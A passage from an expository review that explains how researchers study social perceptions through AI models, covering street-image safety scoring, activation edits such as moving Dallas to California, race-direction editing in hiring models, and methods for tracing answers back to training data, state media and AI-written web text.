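| Repainting crosswalks | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
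| Repairing façades | 4 | +0.52 | 0.11 to 0.95 |
| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Removing graffiti | 4 | +0.40 | 0.12 to 0.67 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Repairing lights | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Trimming trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |
| Removing signs | 5 | −0.63 | −1.29 to −0.15 |

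Accepted edits raised the score by an average of 0.37. In 40 of the 50 scenes, at least one edit raised the score by more than 0.1, and in 24 scenes several did. But nearly half of the edits did not raise it that much, and individual changes ranged from −3.6 to +3.8. A small, realistic repair is unlikely to change a person's rating by almost four points out of ten, so the extreme values suggest that the scoring model is sensitive to something other than the repair.

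The editing itself may have affected the scores. The model learned from ordinary photographs, and nobody has tested it on edited ones. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to tolerate slight shifts in tone and texture, which a person might not notice but which could still affect a score. As a control, the researchers could have the generator make an irrelevant change, such as recolouring a parked car, and measure how much the score moves. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank job applicants can be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes that signal them. Without that comparison, all of the sensitivity to signals of race or gender would have looked like discrimination.

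The results also raise doubts about what the model has learned. Planners often recommend trimming trees so people can see further, yet trimming lowered the average score while adding greenery raised it. Tang and Law suspect that the model has simply learned that more green means safer. Crosswalks are a different problem because they protect people from cars, not robbers, and Place Pulse participants choosing the place that looked "safer" could have had either danger in mind.

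Tang and Law warn in their poster that "a score-changing edit is not automatically evidence". They treat the results as a way to choose which edited pictures to have people compare with the originals, but the pilot included no human ratings. It therefore tests the first claim about graffiti, rather imperfectly, and does not yet test the second.

### Residents' choices in Stockholm

*What Makes a Place Safe?* (Ceccato, Kang and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from local people instead of using Place Pulse. Members of a citizens' panel in Stockholm made 23,710 choices between street photographs from a set of about 5,000. A network trained on these choices then scored roughly a million images from across the city on a scale from 1 to 9.

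The network's average squared error was 0.82, which the researchers describe as close agreement with human perceptions. Whether that is close depends on how much the residents' scores varied. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, always guessing the average would have given an error of 0.81.

Areas of detached houses had the highest average safety score, 5.26, followed by the inner city with 5.04. Mixed areas with no dominant style of planning, which include industry, harbours and big roads, had the lowest, 4.37. The gap of 0.89 is about one standard deviation of the scores across all images, so the network scored many streets in the lowest-scoring areas as safer than many streets with detached houses.

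Ceccato and colleagues then used regression to relate the average scores of 419 small areas to planning style, income, recorded crime and other factors. They ran three versions, two of which allowed for similarities between neighbouring areas. In all three, richer areas had higher scores, and the mixed areas had lower scores than the inner city. The advantage of detached houses was less certain in one version. Recorded crime had no statistically significant link with the scores in any version.

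That last result shows that a safety score based on street images is a poor substitute for crime statistics, even when the people who supplied the judgements live in the city. It doesn't mean that residents misjudge danger. The crime figure combined violence with offences such as pickpocketing, which tends to happen in busy places that look pleasant, and the images were taken mostly by day. Ceccato and colleagues say they aimed to study perceptions, which may not match crime rates.

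The regression also has trouble separating factors that vary together, as trees and income do. The researchers left out unemployment because it was so closely related to income, so the estimate for income partly reflects unemployment. They recommend that planners prioritize mixed areas dominated by roads, though they compared existing areas and changed none. They think many participants had traffic in mind when they chose images near highways as unsafe. If so, a barrier between the pavement and the road might help more than measures against crime.

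### Whose idea of safety?

A model trained on Place Pulse learned from the judgements of people around the world, most of whom had never seen the streets they were judging. Mendoza and colleagues tested how well such judgements carry over to Quezon City in the Philippines. They asked 266 Filipinos to compare 320 photographs of the city, and told them to consider road safety and ignore crime. The researchers then predicted both the local scores and the Place Pulse scores from how much of each image was road, trees, walls and other objects.

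The best local model had an R² of 0.55. The same kind of model had an R² of about 0.12 on Place Pulse, and the best alternative reached 0.17. Mendoza and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared experience of local people and the mixed backgrounds of the global participants.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the data were collected. Each local image appeared in at least 200 comparisons, while each Place Pulse image appeared in about 12 on average. Scores based on 12 comparisons contain a lot of random variation, which no model can predict. The Place Pulse images also come from many countries, and its participants were not told to ignore crime. To isolate the effect of who is judging, researchers would have to ask Filipinos and foreigners the same question about the same photographs, with the same number of comparisons.

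The two models relied on different features. Vehicles and walls lowered the local model's scores most noticeably, whereas the global model gave higher scores to greenery and order. Mendoza and colleagues then used both models to score images from across the city and compared the scores with the locations of crashes in 2020. They classed images within 50 metres of a crash as crash-prone and compared them with images 50 to 100 metres away.

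| Model | Average score, crash-prone | Average score, further away |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 4.76 | 4.75 |
| Global | 4.64 | 4.67 |

They conclude that local people perceive crash-prone places as safer than they are, perhaps because familiarity makes a danger seem normal. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. We can learn almost nothing about how anyone sees the city from a gap of 0.01 on a ten-point scale, and the scores are a model's predictions, not residents' opinions of those places. The comparison also doesn't adjust for traffic. A wide road with good pavements may look safe, be fairly safe for each person who uses it, and still have many crashes because so many people use it.

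Even so, the study raises a fair question about Tang and Law's results. Their edits raised the average score by 0.74 in Santiago and 0.70 in San Francisco, but lowered it slightly in Abuja and Singapore. People in Abuja may care less about fresh paint, or the scoring model may have learned what strangers on the internet look for and work less well on streets unlike those it was trained on. Choosing between these explanations would require asking people who know Abuja.

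### Moving a city inside a model

Language models have no walls to clean, but researchers can change their activations to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to change a city's location as represented in a model's activations. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They then calculated which small change to the activations would bring the probe's prediction closer to a chosen location, made the change, and repeated the process.

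When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires in this way, a classifier that read the country from GPT-Neo's final layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, but the shift was too small to change its answer. In another test, GPT-Neo had to complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Moving cities closer to their true coordinates raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, almost to zero.

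Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model uses its map. The large loss supports that less well than the small gain, because an edit that keeps pushing activations away from their usual values may break the model in general, so that it would also fail at arithmetic or grammar. The researchers left testing on tasks unrelated to geography for future work. The shift towards South America is better evidence, because we wouldn't expect general damage to favour the right continent.

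Newer experiments have mostly used invented arrangements of objects instead of real places. Tehenan and colleagues added a direction for a relation such as "above" to the activations of a small Llama 3.2 model. They counted the edit as a success if the output contained the matching word. This shows that the direction affects the output, but the edit might make the word "above" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the objects are.

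An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on abstract puzzles, such as working out where one object lies from a chain of descriptions. They found that spatial information in the middle layers could affect the answers, but it faded towards the final layers and had only a weak influence on the output. In one case, a probe could partly recover the objects' relative positions from Llama 3's activations (R² = 0.38), yet the model got only 4% of the English questions right. Guessing would normally score higher on a multiple-choice test, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

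### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a more convincing edit, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

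The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model that is easier to interpret. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that the copy replaces some of the model's components with others trained to produce similar results. These new components consist of features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning, like those of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered others and found a path that led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and the idea of a capital to Austin. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

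These paths were only hypotheses about the real model, so the researchers tested them by editing it. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it stopped naming capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

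This is much stronger evidence than the Tokyo experiment because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer that a broken model would be very unlikely to give, and the model gave it. They also checked that features outside the predicted path stayed about the same.

The shortcut shows why an edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. If suppressing Texas had left the answer unchanged, the model might still have used Texas normally, and the shortcut might have compensated when it was suppressed. Strong edits can also have side effects. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may produce activations that the model rarely or never encounters. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state sometimes required a stronger edit.

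Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are selected successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that the model can reason in two steps, but not that it usually does. A question about safety would also be much harder to trace, because the answer could depend on many weak associations instead of a single state, Texas.

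### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited both the input and the model's internals in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés, changing only the name to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview the applicant. The prompt also told the models not to discriminate.

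The open models the researchers tested treated the groups almost equally when given a simple prompt. Differences appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. General oversensitivity to small changes would not consistently favour the same groups.

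The models' written reasoning did not reveal this effect. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. So asking a model why it made a choice can't replace changing the input and checking whether the choice changes.

Karvonen and Marks then looked for directions in the activations that correspond to race and gender. For race, they averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u with a length of 1. They edited each set of activations v with

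v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average position is 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, b is 2. Applicants at 2.7 and 0.8 would both move to 2, and nothing at right angles to the race direction would change.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on the open models, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in prestige and many other ways, so this result alone wouldn't show that race was the reason. But the researchers had found the race direction in a separate set of invented texts, and neutralising it greatly reduced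 the preference. The internal edit thus helped to identify a cause that changes to the input could not isolate.

The direction may still represent more than race, because the texts about Black and White people could also differ in associations with income, region or politics. The edit would then remove some of those associations too. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check whether the edit damaged the model.

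| Model | Change in MMLU score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 |

They also found that the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points where the models had shown no bias. In early trials, they had set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint. That worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. A researcher who only checked whether the gap had disappeared might have counted the Gemma 3 result as a success, because a model that accepts nobody shows no gap. Even the MMLU results could miss narrower damage, such as worse answers about the history of segregation.

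### From an edit to a claim about society

The hiring experiments show that signals of race and gender affected these models' decisions in these situations, but they would be a poor guide to how American employers behave. In a field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés and found that applicants with White-sounding names got more replies. The models showed the opposite racial preference. Post-training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but this is a guess, because the experiments did not compare base and post-trained models.

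Suppose a researcher studying the question about Germany and Brazil finds features for poverty, violent crime and travel warnings that are active when a model considers Brazil. The researcher suppresses each in turn, along with some unrelated features as a control. If the preference for Germany shrinks only when the poverty features are suppressed, and the model still answers other questions about Brazil correctly, then its answer depends partly on poverty. This would be a finding about the model that no ranking or probe could provide.

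Such a test would not show whether the model's link between poverty and danger comes from accurate crime reports, prejudiced writing or post-training. To support a claim about prejudice, the researcher would need to show that people make the same connection, for instance by describing to them two places with the same murder rate but different incomes. A claim about danger would require crime records and a way to separate poverty from everything that comes with it.

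Street-image models make part of this easier, because they are trained on study participants' choices about which streets look safer. If a model gives lower safety scores to streets with foreign shop signs, researchers can check whether participants rejected streets with such signs, then show new participants pictures with the signs edited. A language model is trained on billions of sentences by people who were never asked about safety, so researchers must first find out which sentences influenced its answer.

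## Tracing answers back to the training data

Researchers have four main ways to find out which text led a model to favour Germany over Brazil. The table lists them from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What the researcher needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search for matching text | The corpus and an index of it | The model could have learned from this wording |
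| Count co-occurrences | The corpus or a large sample of it | The answer fits a pattern in the text |
| Estimate influence with gradients | The corpus, the model's parameters and a lot of computing power | More weight on a passage would probably change the answer, if the approximations hold |
| Retrain without the suspected text | The corpus, the training code and enough money to train several models | The text affects the answer |

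All four require the corpus. The companies behind most leading models keep theirs secret, so nearly all of this research uses smaller, open models.

### Searching for the same words

Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so a search engine called infini-gram uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where "Brazil is dangerous" occurs are therefore next to each other. A program can find them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion positions this way takes about 42 steps.

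*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces answers from the open OLMo models to their training data in about 4.5 seconds each. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they fit the topic. In one example, it traced a line in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits.

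The developers warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned an idea from a thousand pages with different wording, but the search will return the one page whose wording matches the answer's. The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and on longer passages OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

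Searching is even less useful for the question about Germany and Brazil, because the answer is one word that occurs in millions of documents. A researcher would have to guess which statements influenced the answer, such as "Brazil is dangerous", and search for those.

### Counting words near a country's name

Counting works even if no sentence in the training data states the answer. The researcher counts how often each country's name appears within, say, ten words of "safe" or "dangerous". The counts in this example are invented.

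| | Germany | Brazil | Germany divided by Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 5 |
| Near "safe" | 8,000 | 1,600 | 5 |
| Near "dangerous" | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Near "safe", per 10,000 mentions | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Near "dangerous", per 10,000 mentions | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

In the raw counts, Germany appears near "safe" five times as often as Brazil does, and near "dangerous" 1.5 times as often. Both ratios are misleading because the corpus mentions Germany five times as often. After correcting for coverage, the two countries are equally likely to appear near "safe", but Brazil is more than three times as likely to appear near "dangerous", which accounts for all of Germany's better reputation in this corpus.

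The correction doesn't account for what the words mean in context. "Brazil looked dangerous from every corner" is about football, and "Brazil is less dangerous than it was" describes an improvement. Country names can also be ambiguous. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted countries in the captions of a large image collection and found that China had the most mentions, but only 23% of those images showed a person. Some of those captions may have used "china" to mean tableware.

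The corrected count also isn't always the right one for explaining a model's answer. A model might name Germany partly because it is the more common word, so a researcher should test both the raw and corrected counts. This is the difference between the availability and pattern biases that Kerche and colleagues proposed but couldn't measure.

### Countries that models underpredict

The clearest evidence that raw coverage affects output comes from Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*. They gave ten models 955 variations on "I live in" and calculated the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the English speakers across all 127. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

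The study counts a country as erased if its share of English speakers is more than three times its probability in the model. At least one model erased 22 of the countries, and all ten erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. To measure the total, the researchers used

erasure = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a country's share of English speakers, q is its probability in the model, and the sum covers only the erased countries. A country with 10% of the speakers and a probability of 2% would add 0.10 × log 5, or 0.16.

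GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, had an erasure of 0.46 when the researchers compared its probabilities with each country's share of English speakers. The figure fell to 0.08 when they used each country's share of mentions in the training corpus instead. So the model's probabilities followed the text much more closely than the population. Schwöbel and colleagues call the training data a likely cause but note that they did not test this by changing the corpus.

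They also compared the corpus directly with the numbers of English speakers and got 0.46 again. Counting the names would therefore have been enough to show which countries the corpus underrepresents, without using the model, though the model is more useful when the corpus is secret.

The measure depends on a choice of baseline. As *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) explains, the measure implies that if 10% of English speakers were Indian, a model should complete "I live in" with "India" 10% of the time. That might be a reasonable goal for a developer, but it is a strange prediction about text, because many English speakers rarely write in English and people often write about countries they don't live in.

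Image collections have similar gaps. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compared how often countries appear in three sets of captioned images with the real-world distribution of the things pictured. On average, about a third of countries were underrepresented and a third overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Haiti and Zimbabwe were often underrepresented.

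### Tracing kimonos and chicken

Some researchers also check whether the documents that mention two things are about both. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, called MEMOED, in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They gave the open model OLMo-7B unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, then searched the training corpus for the foods and clothes named in them.

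A document counts as evidence for a link between an item and a culture if it mentions that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and if the two names are close enough for the model to have processed them together. If the culture has fewer mentions than the others, but at least half as many, the two names must be within two sentences of each other. The contribution score is

score = documents that count as evidence / all documents that mention the item

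If 1,000 documents mentioned kimonos and 200 of them counted as evidence for Japan, Japan's score would be 0.2. MEMOED classes an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model produced the item. (For five cultures or fewer it uses a simpler rule.)

By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the different foods it named and 26% of the clothes. But the memorised items appeared in only about 4% of the responses about food and under 1% of those about clothing. Most responses contained generic items like chicken or T-shirts. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. It also used items from one culture in responses about another,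 such as kimonos for South Koreans.

A researcher who used these answers to study what people wear would mostly learn that "T-shirt" is a common word. The study is more convincing about this than about memorisation, because it didn't test whether the model would stop mentioning kimonos if the documents were removed from its training data. The threshold for memorisation is also flawed. No score in a set of six or seven can be 2.6 standard deviations above the set's average, so an item that the model produced for six or seven cultures could never count as memorised.

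### Political opinions in open corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) used language models to classify large samples of documents from six training datasets by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by ratios ranging from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

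The researchers then scored the documents' support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration, and asked the models trained on those documents about the same policies. The average correlation between a dataset's positions and its model's positions was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the base version of OLMo 3, which suggests that the pattern does not require post-training.

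This is limited evidence that each model learned its positions from its own corpus, because the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match a corpus it had never been trained on almost as well, and we can't expect to detect the difference with only eight policies. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal. The ratio is also based on documents rather than people, and one campaign group can publish thousands of pages.

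### When a mismatch looks like amplification

Researchers testing Graham's claim that AI amplifies the bias in its training data have to choose which part of that data to compare with the model's output, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in pictures made by Stable Diffusion with the share in its training images for 62 occupations. They used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt and occupation. For each occupation they calculated

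amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. About 25% of the training images of engineers showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. That gives an amplification of 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

But people write captions differently from prompts. In captions, they often mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training images, but for only 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. In the training images with those captions, only 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated pictures, so amplification for engineers falls from 15 points to zero.

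| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The figure in the last row is a lower bound, because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify the gender to draw. Leaving out those captions raises the figure to 2.05. So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike things, but some remained.

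This doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and nearly always gets a man, because the model still shows them a smaller share of women than appears among engineers in the training images. But a researcher who used the generated pictures to estimate that share would get 10% instead of 25%. The model has learned what people picture when a caption just says "engineer", which differs from both the training images as a whole and the profession.

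The same could happen with countries. Travel writers may call a city safe mainly when they expect readers to doubt it. "Safe" might then appear near Brazilian cities more often than near German ones, even if all the writers consider German cities safer.

### Estimating the influence of one passage

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if training had given more weight to a particular passage, without training the model again. The usual formula is

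I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each symbol has a specific meaning:

- z is the passage, such as a travel warning about Brazil.
- θ is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- f(θ) is the output to explain, such as the log-odds of answering "Germany" rather than "Brazil".
- ∇f(θ) is its gradient, a list of how fast f changes as each parameter increases.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the passage, which is larger the worse the model predicts it, and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss.
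- H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the overall training loss for each parameter changes as every parameter changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ means that we multiply two lists number by number and add the results.

The passage's gradient shows which way the passage pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that push into how far the parameters would actually move, given that the rest of the corpus resists the change. ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss.

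Suppose a model had one parameter, with ∇f = 3, ∇L = −2 and H = 4. The influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so the passage would raise the log-odds of Germany by 1.5 per unit of weight. If the corpus has a billion passages of equal weight, one extra copy adds about a billionth of a unit, and the log-odds rise by about 0.0000000015. A preference for Germany could therefore come from millions of passages that each have little effect.

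The formula makes several approximations. It assumes that training reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point. It also treats the effect as proportional to the weight, so the estimated effect of removing a thousand similar passages is the sum of their separate effects. If each passage could substitute for the others, the real effect of removing them all could be much larger.

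The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to calculate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that let the method work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In its experiments, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt. A sentence that mentions Brazil before danger might therefore have little effect on the model's answer to a prompt that mentions danger first.

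Results since then have been discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether training had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that changing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

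Such estimates are hard even to check when they concern a reputation. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a related method, used a test based on facts. Researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, find the facts it gets right only after that training, and check whether the method picks out the texts that state them. This test doesn't work for the belief that Brazil is dangerous, because the model could have picked it up from crime novels, film plots and hotel reviews rather than from any one text.

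### Training again without the suspected text

Removing text and retraining the model measures the effect that influence functions estimate. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that differed only in their training text. A score of 50% on their paired sentences means that a model has no overall preference for the stereotype.

Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. Mixing two corpora also had no steady effect. As the second corpus's share rose from 0 to 100%, the stereotype scores on one benchmark were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9%.

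Chance could explain much of this. On the same benchmark, the scores of the ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. The scores of five such copies would typically span about two points, and those of these five models span 2.5. The study used only one model per corpus.

Chance is a bigger problem for narrow categories. On one benchmark, removing any of the sources raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. This pattern may be due to chance, because every comparison used the same original model. Scores in this category had varied by 19 points between seeds, so if that model happened to score low, every other model would look worse by comparison. To separate the effect of removing Reddit from chance, researchers would need several models trained on the full corpus and several trained without Reddit.

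Removing text can also leave a model's answer unchanged because other text carries the same information, as Karkada and colleagues found with the months. So even if a model trained without travel warnings still favoured Germany, the warnings could have affected the original model.

### Following state media into a model

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* to explain why commercial models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of comparisons.

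The team first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page that accompanies the study, they compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in articles scripted by the state or published in an official Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, so the overall figure would greatly understate how much of the political text came from the state.

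They then added text instead of removing it, which takes much less computation because researchers can continue training a finished model. They trained Llama 2 further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the team also trained models on other state-controlled news and on general Chinese web text. Without those comparisons, they could not have ruled out that any extra training in Chinese would cause the shift.

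The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in commercial models comes from it, because the added documents came at the end of training, with no later training to dilute their effect. Chinese text unrelated to the state could also be more favourable to China than English text is.

Waight and colleagues couldn't search the commercial models' corpora, so they tested whether the models had memorised distinctive official phrases from state media. When given the first half of a phrase, the models completed it correctly 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. Messing, one of the team, later found much higher rates in newer models. These results are good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though they could have come from pages that quoted state media to criticise it.

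### How the web changes without society changing

Even a complete record of a model's training text would cover only what developers could collect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million articles from state and public broadcasters and news agencies in FineWeb, a widely used family of open corpora. Outlets whose governments control their editorial line accounted for 39% of the English pages from this group in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

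Most of the recent rise came after independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages, while far fewer government-controlled outlets did, so the rise is not good evidence of a collapse in independent public broadcasting. The researchers also applied 2025 labels to every year, which had moved the American agency behind Voice of America into the controlled group. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

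State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but their share was much larger in some languages with little online text, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). A model's answers in Uyghur may therefore reflect which organisations publish in Uyghur more than what Uyghurs think.

### Text that models wrote

Newer corpora also contain a lot of AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from the public web archive Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI wrote or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Since early 2025, the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

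*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Both studies used the same archive and had a detector in common. But the Pew figure is the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors and left out very short pages. If a detector misses half of all AI-written pages, the flagged share will be about half the true share. Language doesn't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

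The Pew study found signs of AI writing on more than a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10 to 15% of each sample, according to Pew Research Center.

These figures don't measure the share of AI text in any particular model's training data, because developers filter what they collect, combine pages from many years and deliberately add AI-written text.

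Where the AI text appears matters as much for studying society as how much of it there is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it was on 12% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27% of pages from the least connected. The least connected sites include small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, where a researcher would hope to find ordinary people describing their own towns.

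Such pages can still reflect people. If a café owner in Recife asks a chatbot to write a page about the neighbourhood, the owner supplies some of the facts and decides whether to publish the result. But the chatbot chooses many of the adjectives, which co-occurrence methods count. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of words typical of AI writing, including "vibrant". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. A researcher comparing corpora from those years might conclude that people had come to see their cities as livelier, when they had only started using chatbots to describe them.

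The same process could reinforce a reputation. If chatbots tend to mention crime when they write about Brazil, their text will add more instances of "dangerous" near "Brazil" to the next corpus, even if neither crime in Brazil nor people's opinion of the country has changed. Researchers can largely avoid this by using only pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but then they can't study anything people have written since.

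## Training models on data chosen by the researcher

Researchers can choose a model's whole training corpus instead of removing one part, such as Reddit, from a corpus that somebody else assembled. They then know what the model could have learned from, which outsiders usually can't find out. The other steps between a society and the model's answer, from what gets recorded to how the question is worded, remain uncertain.

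Most researchers who choose their own training data build historical models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Others train a model on data from a system whose rules they already know, such as the movements of planets, and test whether the model has learned those rules.

### A model from 1930 and its twin

Talkie, released in April 2026, is one of the largest historical models, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. With a German model of the same kind, researchers could test Creanga and Dinu's suspicion that knowledge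 of modern warming distorts how models read old weather reports.

Talkie's makers also trained a twin model on modern web pages from FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. On average, Talkie did worse on standard tests. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

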